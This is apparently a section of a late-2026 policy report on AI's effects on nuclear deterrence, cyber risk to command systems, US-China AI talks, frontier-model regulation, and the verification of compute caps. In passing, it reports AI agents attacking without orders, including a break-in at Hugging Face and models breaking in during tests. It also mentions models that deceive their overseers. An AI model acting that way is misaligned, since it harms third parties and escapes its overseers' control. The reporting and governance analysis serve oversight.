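Second-strike capability depends on weapons that an enemy can't find. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues that this protection is disappearing. AI can combine data from satellites, drones, cameras and hacked phones to track targets that survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles, he argues. He compares this with the phone apps that insurers use to monitor drivers. By recording speed, braking and location, an insurer can learn how a customer normally drives, until it can tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. Similarly, an army could learn the habits of a missile crew. Bracken expects the next 15 years to be intrinsically more dangerous for this and other reasons.

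Fearon argues that deterrence would survive even superintelligence. To disarm a major nuclear power, a state would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, thinks that if the defender used enough decoys, combining the sensor data might be too hard for any possible computer.

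To see why small failures matter so much, suppose the defender has 12 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker's chances of destroying each one are independent.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 12 submarines | Chance of destroying all 112 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 89% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Even an attacker 99% sure of destroying each target would probably miss at least one, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Bracken's argument is strongest when the chances of destroying each target are not independent. If an attacker found one method that revealed every submarine, or hacked the system that tracked every launcher, it could quickly go from finding a few weapons to finding nearly all. Countries with small or poorly hidden arsenals would also be much easier to disarm, and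 Fearon's claim covers only states that have taken care to protect their forces.

The defender can also respond. Fearon suggests more decoys, random movements and bombers kept in the air. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes that enemy ships can't reach. Bracken himself writes that advantages in military technology don't last long, because rivals copy or counter them. The two mainly disagree about the period before the defender adapts. A state might need years to build new launchers or change its procedures, and its leaders could feel vulnerable during that time.

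### Missile defence

AI could help a state shoot down incoming missiles by tracking them faster and telling warheads from decoys. In January 2025 Trump announced the Golden Dome, a plan for much stronger American air and missile defences. A shield that stopped 90% of warheads would not protect a country from a full attack of 400, since 40 would still get through. But if the country struck first and destroyed 95% of its rival's arsenal, only 20 warheads would be left, and the shield would let through two. The rival may therefore see even an imperfect shield as preparation for a first strike.

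Fearon thinks a nearly perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. A rival can add missiles and decoys, or use hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably. It can also use weapons other than missiles, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Fearon links Poseidon's development partly to Russian worries about American missile defence. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

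These countermeasures might preserve deterrence and still make nuclear war more likely. Bombs hidden abroad could fall into other hands or explode by accident. Fearon suggests that a state afraid of hacking could program its missiles before launch and cut off all later contact, but its leaders could not then call them back. He acknowledges that such steps could bring "dangers and heightened risks". His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that no country could safely start a nuclear war than to the claim that no country would enter one unintentionally.

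Fearon also concludes that AGI would give a country less power over its rivals than Aschenbrenner expects. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If AGI made the United States or China far richer and better armed, the other could still threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its vital interests. Fearon writes that a conflict between nuclear powers is less like a wrestling match than an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can hold out against the stronger one. This is a good reason not to panic about coming second in AI, but competing over who will run a greater risk of nuclear war is itself dangerous.

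### Cyberattacks on command systems

An attacker might not need to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons if it could stop orders from reaching them. AI could speed up the search for weaknesses in the rival's communications, and Fearon considers whether a superintelligent system could disable nuclear command systems or the weapons themselves. He expects states to respond by disconnecting these systems from all outside networks (air-gapping) and by using strong encryption with printed code tables. Submarines and mobile launchers still have to receive some signals by radio, so they can never be fully isolated.

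Fearon also thinks a successful attack on communications would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to launch missiles or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact. He has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officials who run the system, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

An attack could cause a war even if it disarmed nobody. Suppose a government loses contact with half its submarines during a crisis. The cause could be a fault, a spy who broke something by mistake, or the first step of a nuclear attack. If leaders fear they will soon be unable to give orders, they have a reason to use their weapons while they still can.

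American and Chinese experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University described a similar danger in 2026, according to the Pakistani outlet BOL News. One country's defensive AI system might respond automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country could mistake that response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials on either side understood what had happened. An AI agent might also attack without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and a government that found such an intrusion in its command network would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

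Cyber operations could also make states more cautious. Fearon observes that a military which suspects hidden intruders in its systems can't be sure that a complex attack will work. If both sides have this doubt, each has less reason to launch one. But a country that doubts its ability to retaliate is more likely to feel exposed.

### Fear of a rival's AGI

A government might strike because it believes that a rival's AGI will soon remove its nuclear deterrent, even if that belief is wrong. Mueller and Brundage both make this point in the RAND collection. Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned nuclear attack for this reason, since retaliation would be almost certain and the rival's success would not be. (Attacks on AI projects themselves, with conventional weapons or hackers, are more plausible.)

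Payne's games provide weak evidence on this kind of reasoning. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. But Payne had told the rising power that the opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating their instructions.

Fearon is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Suppose a leader expects a loss of B if the rival strikes first and a smaller loss of A if the leader strikes first and faces weaker retaliation. If q is the chance that the rival really is about to attack, waiting costs q × B on average, so striking looks better when

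q > A/B.

With today's forces, striking first might reduce the loss only from 100 to 90, so the leader would have to be more than 90% sure that the rival was about to attack. If AI made it possible to destroy most of the rival's weapons, a first strike might cut the loss to 30, and the leader would have to be only more than 30% sure. The rival's leader, knowing this, would also have more reason to strike first.

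In the table on early warning, a system with one false alarm in 10,000 days gives alarms in a severe crisis that are real half the time. A leader who needs to be 90% sure of an attack would wait after such an alarm, but one who needs to be only 30% sure would launch. Better first-strike weapons could lower the certainty a leader needs, so that the same false alarm leads to a launch. Real leaders do not decide by formula, and many would refuse to kill millions of people whatever the calculation. The example still suggests that reducing false alarms will not be enough if AI also makes first strikes more effective.

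### What the nuclear powers have promised

The seven states that Jensen and colleagues count are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, though Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

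These promises are useful but weak. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The promises also cover little of the rest of the command system, so a president could order a launch after reading a false report from a chatbot without breaking the promise of human control.

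In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general, with only North Korea and Russia voting against. A year later it passed one on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the two countries had little to lose by voting yes. Their votes suggest that they accept the principle of human control over launches but do not want other countries to influence how they use AI elsewhere in their nuclear command systems.

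Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have proposed more specific rules. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also suggested a military hotline for AI incidents.

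Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. One country might use the phrase for an officer who spends ten minutes examining the original sensor data, and the other for an officer who has 30 seconds to veto a plan that a machine has prepared. Both could say they had kept their promise. Neither government has formally adopted the proposals, according to BOL News, and each worries that limits on military AI would help the other.

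### Arms control after New START

The wider system of nuclear agreements has weakened at the same time. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal was too small while China was also building up its own. In May, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their five-yearly review without agreeing on a text.

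Several nuclear powers are strengthening their forces. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, its third such test since the 1980s and its second in two years. The United States is pursuing better missile defences. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, says it is also pursuing limited nuclear options that it could use to manage escalation in a conventional war.

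The end of New START matters for AI because the treaty also gave each side information about the other. The two countries exchanged data, notified each other of changes and, until 2020, inspected each other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without such information, a government has to rely more on satellite images and intelligence reports to judge what its rival is doing, and AI increasingly helps to interpret them. Errors will be harder to catch without agreed figures to check them against.

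Perry World House nevertheless hopes governments might make progress on AI and nuclear weapons even while ordinary arms control is stuck, because concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation. It answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for agreements to keep up by arguing that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could remain useful for years. That is probably true of missile-warning systems, which governments take years to replace and test, but it is less true of office software. The false report about the Chinese ship required only an analyst with a chatbot, and the Pentagon had announced its plan to spread such tools across the military only a few months before.

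## What regulators can do, and whether agreements can be checked

Each kind of pressure on developers needs its own remedy. A law that slowed OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow Z.ai, and a treaty between the United States and China would not settle who decides how the Pentagon uses Claude. Most of the remedies are still bills or proposals, and the table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

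| Pressure | Instrument | What it does | Status | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between firms | Common safety rules | Make every developer bear similar costs | EU powers in force since August; three proposals in the US Congress | Developers outside the law's reach |
| | Review before release | Gives officials time to test a model | Voluntary in the United States since June | Models that companies use only internally |
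| | Liability | Makes a careless developer pay for harm | Ordinary lawsuits; a stricter rule in one US proposal | Harm greater than the company can pay for |
| | Permission to slow down together | Lets rivals agree on a pace | Companies asked for help in September; Trump refused a slowdown | Chinese developers |
| Competition between states | Talks and an incident channel | Reduce misunderstandings | Agreed in September | The pace of development |
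| | Binding limits | Cap the most dangerous work | Proposals only | Progress that needs little computing power |
| Governments against companies | A law on when officials may block a model | Replaces improvised orders with a known procedure | Part of all three US proposals | Disputes over military contracts |
| Nuclear risk | Military crisis talks | Help officers to clear up accidents | Under way; a written agreement is unfinished | False intelligence inside one government |

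### Rules for companies

The main American rule on releases is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A developer can choose to show the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to selected partners. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The Treasury runs a clearing house where companies and agencies can coordinate repairs to software flaws that AI finds.

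The White House had planned to sign a stricter version in May. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that the proposed window was 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony after an overnight campaign by Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, among others. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China. This is one of the clearest cases of rivalry weakening a safety rule, because the two versions can be compared and the window shrank by two-thirds. But Musk and Zuckerberg run AI companies, so they had commercial reasons to object regardless of China.

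A 30-day review barely affects a developer's competitive position if its rivals go through it too. A company with a three-month lead that volunteered alone would lose up to a third of that lead. The order can't guarantee that all developers take part, because it rules out any compulsory licence or approval. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that companies with government contracts may in practice have to take part, which would cover most of the leading American developers.

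The review also tests only for hacking ability, so it would not detect a model that was good at deceiving its overseers or designing weapons. It begins only when a company is nearly ready to release the model, but the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, and a company could use AI to speed up its own research for months without releasing anything.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could fill part of this gap because they would see models during development. But the promises are voluntary, and an evaluator who found something alarming could not order the company to stop.

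Ten days after Trump signed an order that excluded compulsory approval, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic block two models. The government therefore had a polite procedure without force and a forceful one without a procedure. A statute could combine the two. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

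- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

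The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Altman asked for in September, because it could hold all the American companies to the same pace. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, half a year after the date by which Brundage expects computers to outdo people at almost all computer work. Part of that delay is hard to avoid, because a regulator needs time to hire engineers and write tests.

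Its liability rule would cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had no contract with OpenAI. Without it, the victim might have to prove that the developer was negligent, which is difficult when nobody fully understands why a model acted as it did. Liability can't replace the other rules, since a court acts only after the harm.

### The European Union's powers

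The European Union already has a binding law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The law applies to every company that sells in Europe, including Chinese developers.

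The largest possible fine for Anthropic, 3% of revenue at the October rate, would be about $2.4 billion. The company will owe almost $6 billion a month for computing power, so the fine would equal about 12 days of those payments. A company that thought it was about to win the race might pay it. Losing European customers would be a much greater threat, but the Commission would have to accept that European firms would lose the best models at the same time.

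The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models during tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If the lawyers are right, the strongest AI law in the West applies to products but not to the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened.

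### Letting rivals slow down together

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because that usually raises prices. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to train their next models more slowly might look like such an agreement. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge their plan. The letter would not stop a customer or a competitor from suing.

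A stronger tool is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. A president who wanted a common slowdown could start the process without waiting for Congress.

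Sacks suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to hold back newer rivals, and a private agreement would make that easier than a law. The government could reduce the danger by attending the meetings, opening the agreement to any developer, setting an end date and excluding prices from it. The collective action problem that Anthropic's policy describes would remain, because a developer could refuse to join, and only a law could bind it.

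### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024. At the summit the two governments set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

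The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts might cover an AI agent loose in a power company's network, but perhaps not one that had broken into a software site. Before Washington could send an alert, it would also have to learn of the incident from the company concerned, which is easier if the law requires companies to report incidents.

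If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Beijing would be more likely to believe the explanation if the two sides had already used the channel to disclose small, embarrassing incidents that they could have kept quiet.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help both countries without limiting either, and would be a small version of the sharing of safety methods that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

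Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). Back at the White House, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China's account comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American government had not published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared, so its side rests on what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

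| Subject | American officials' remarks | China's official account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The two countries will set some jointly | No mention |
| Military use | No major military operation without a person involved | No mention |
| Human control | People should stay involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Next step | No date or details | An action plan for the whole relationship, also without a date |

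The military understanding is the most specific item. Bessent announced it in a television interview (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It goes further than the earlier pledges on nuclear weapons because it covers all major operations, but like them it would not stop a person from acting on a machine's false report. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

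Ordinary military contacts have gone further than the AI talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. An agreement on preventing accidents is unfinished, partly because American officials disagree about it. These talks would help in a case like that of the Chinese ship if the officers had time to call.

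Sceptics think the summits mainly benefit Beijing. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes the political scientist Kuo Yu-jen as saying that they achieved Xi's goal, to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day the two leaders met. A large bargain is also difficult because the trade board that the countries created in May appears to leave out semiconductors, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Chips are what China most wants from the United States in this field, so American negotiators who can't discuss them have little to offer in return for limits on AI.

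Even so, Trump went from dismissing the dangers in September to saying of superintelligence two months later that the "problem is, it may be too super". If the real payoffs resemble those in Katzke and Futerman's example, in which states need very little trust to hold back, modest steps could matter a great deal. But nothing the two governments have announced would slow either of them down, and Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow regulation that stifled the technology.

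Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to widen the discussion by using the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The G20 decides by consensus, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The compact will therefore probably contain principles that Washington can accept. Independent checks would be its most useful part, because governments would have to work out what an inspector is allowed to see, which is also the hardest question in any treaty.

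### Proposals for binding limits

Several people have proposed limits that go much further, and they disagree mainly about when the limits should begin. MIRI researchers, including Barnett and Abecassis, want them now. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Groups of more than 16 advanced chips would have to be kept at monitored sites. Smaller groups pose little risk, because even 16 H100-class chips would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit.

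Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the name "Plan A" for a less complete halt. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he describes a strong international agreement that removes most of the pressure to race and lets developers slow down for perhaps ten years while they spend heavily on safety. His other plans are fallbacks for when there is less political will. In the last of them, a few worried employees do what they can inside a company that doesn't share their concern. Unlike Aschenbrenner's strategy, Plan A doesn't require anyone to win the race first.

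The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that governments hold a convention when an intelligence explosion begins, to negotiate the treaties it requires. Governments would find it easier to promise this today than to give up a technology. But they would have to agree on what counts as the beginning, and MAIM has the same difficulty with its red line. They would also be negotiating when the leader had the most to lose by stopping.

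Any of these plans would need inspectors. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The nuclear agency can count uranium and measure its enrichment, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and researchers often misjudge what a model can do. Proposals for verification therefore focus on the hardware.

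### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to what 40,000 advanced chips can do in 100 days. To exceed the limit, a cheater needs at least that many chips, in one place or a few, and enough electricity to run them.

Inspectors would begin with a register of advanced chips. Very few companies can make these chips, so the factories could report every one, and owners could report any they moved or sold. The register would also have to include chips that already exist, which is its weakest point. If the parties had to account for 20 million chips and the register was 99% accurate, 200,000 would be missing, enough for five runs of the permitted size at once. A gap that large is possible, since CNAS estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

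Missing chips matter less if nobody can use them without being noticed. Each chip in this class draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 40,000 of them need about 56 megawatts, roughly as much as 45,000 American homes. Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat, and intelligence agencies can look for large power contracts. A state could hide such a site inside a steelworks or spread the chips over several places, but either would be slower and more expensive.

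At declared sites, inspectors would compare the chips with the register. They don't need to look at all of them. If a share f of the chips is missing or different from the declaration, and they check n at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding one, whether the site has 4,000 chips or 400,000. Under New START, each country similarly declared its whole force and the other made up to 18 inspections a year. If inspectors visit every 30 days, a cheater can complete less than a third of a 100-day training run between visits.

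### Checking what a data centre trained

Counting chips is not enough, because chips training a forbidden model look the same as chips answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including the data, the code and successive versions of the model. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on trusted chips and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

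The same formula gives the amount they would have to repeat. Suppose the developer divides the record into 1,000 parts and fakes some to hide other work.

| Share of the record that is false | Parts to repeat for a 95% chance of catching it | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 5.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 29.9% |

Large violations are easier to catch than small ones, which is acceptable if only a large violation would give the cheater a decisive advantage. Newer training methods make violations harder to detect. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. Most of that computing looks like ordinary use of a finished model, so a cheater could disguise it as serving customers. An agreement might have to cover running models as well as training them, which would mean monitoring far more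 of the industry.

Governments could use several methods to check an agreement. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each approach had a 40% chance of catching a given violation and all six were independent, a cheater would escape all of them about 5% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a state that controlled the site, the staff and the police could weaken several approaches at once. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these technologies.

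### Protecting secrets

A trained model is a file that may have cost billions of dollars and that a thief could copy in hours. Neither the developer nor its government would let a foreign inspector open it, so inspectors would have to confirm facts about the model without seeing it.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file. Nobody can rebuild the file from the code, but any change to the file changes the code. By handing over fingerprints during training, a developer can commit itself to one account of the run without revealing anything useful. Repeating parts of the run is more sensitive because it requires the real data and model. This could be done in a sealed building on the developer's own territory, on machines that both sides had examined, with no outside connection and only a yes or no answer leaving the building.

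Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem when the United States and Russia wanted to prove that a container held a real warhead without revealing its design. In the 1990s, scientists from both countries worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on devices that measured the radiation inside and showed only a green or a red light. The host worried that the device might record secrets, and the inspector worried that the host had rigged it to show green. AI inspections would raise both worries, and modern chips are much harder to examine for hidden functions than a radiation detector is.

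A simpler agreement can be checked with less intrusion. If two governments promised only to test models before release and publish the results, each could see what the other had released and repeat many of the tests itself. Neither could see what the other kept private, so this kind of checking would suit an agreement on products better than one meant to prevent a secret race.

### Why a fixed cap wears out

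Even perfect inspections would not keep a cap on computing power effective for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every h years, a run at the cap after t years is worth

2^(t/h)

times as much as it was at the start. With a halving every year, a fixed cap permits eight times the effective training after three years. A study by Epoch AI researchers, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the requirement had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14.

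| Time for the requirement to halve | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 181 times |

The parties could lower the cap every year to compensate, but inspections would then become harder. After three yearly halvings, the run that once took 40,000 chips would take 5,000. These chips would need about 7 megawatts, no more than a large factory uses, so inspectors would have many more places to search. The 200,000 chips missing from the register would be enough for 40 such runs.

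MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors might be able to enforce this for large experiments, which need chips, but they couldn't detect mathematical work done on paper. Barnett considers progress in efficiency almost impossible to undo, so delaying a cap would make it weaker.

The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because part of the past improvement came from experiments that used a great deal of computing power, and a cap would slow those too. A ten-year treaty would still need regular revision, but one meant to give safety researchers two or three more years, as Amodei wants, could work with an imperfect cap.

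### Is agreement out of reach?

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues in detail that binding cooperation on AI is nearly impossible at present. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them by itself, so it has no reason to accept a treaty that limits its choices. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. The international bodies that might run a treaty can't enforce anything, and those that work by consensus tend to settle on what the least willing member will accept.

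Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee. The EU set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major labs spend in a week. It cites an estimate that capital spending by the large cloud companies would reach $527 billion in 2026. Four companies alone now plan to spend at least $720 billion, so the imbalance is larger than Chatham House thought.

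The claim about the United States is the least convincing. A country can regulate its own companies without an agreement, but Trump and Johnson refused to do so because of China. An agreement that bound China would remove that reason, so the United States does have something to gain if their reason is sincere.

The objection about China is more serious. Sealed checks could answer it in principle, but nobody has shown that they work on a large model, and Chinese officials would have to trust hardware designed by American companies. China may also dislike a cap that freezes its disadvantage in chips. Equal caps would help with that, but the United States would have to give up part of its advantage in computing power, which Washington has spent four years protecting.

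Past arms control offers some encouragement. For years the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and disagreement over inspections blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 the two sides instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and left underground tests legal. They agreed to intrusive inspections only in 1987. The equivalent for AI would be to start with what outsiders can already see, such as very large data centres, chip factories and released models. However, the nuclear powers took 24 years to get from the 1963 treaty to the 1987 one, and AI may not allow that much time.

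Countries can also lower some risks without a treaty. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the ability to withstand AI accidents is a competitive advantage, because accident losses reduce what a country gains from AI. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 30 to accidents, while a rival starts a year later with the same gains but loses only 10. The first accumulates 70 a year and the second 90, so the second has the larger total from four and a half years after the first started.

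This gives even a government that cares only about winning a reason to invest in safety. The reason doesn't apply if the first year brings a decisive advantage, or if one country's accident is large enough to ruin both. The measures Jackson has in mind, such as stronger infrastructure and better emergency preparation, also concern how people use AI more than how fast companies develop it.

Chatham House expects serious governance to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The test ban supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But they could move that quickly because they could already detect tests in the air. If governments had no chip register, no trained inspectors and no tested way to examine a model without stealing it when an AI crisis came, they would have to negotiate first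 and build the tools afterwards, while development continued. They could start on all three now without agreeing on any limit.
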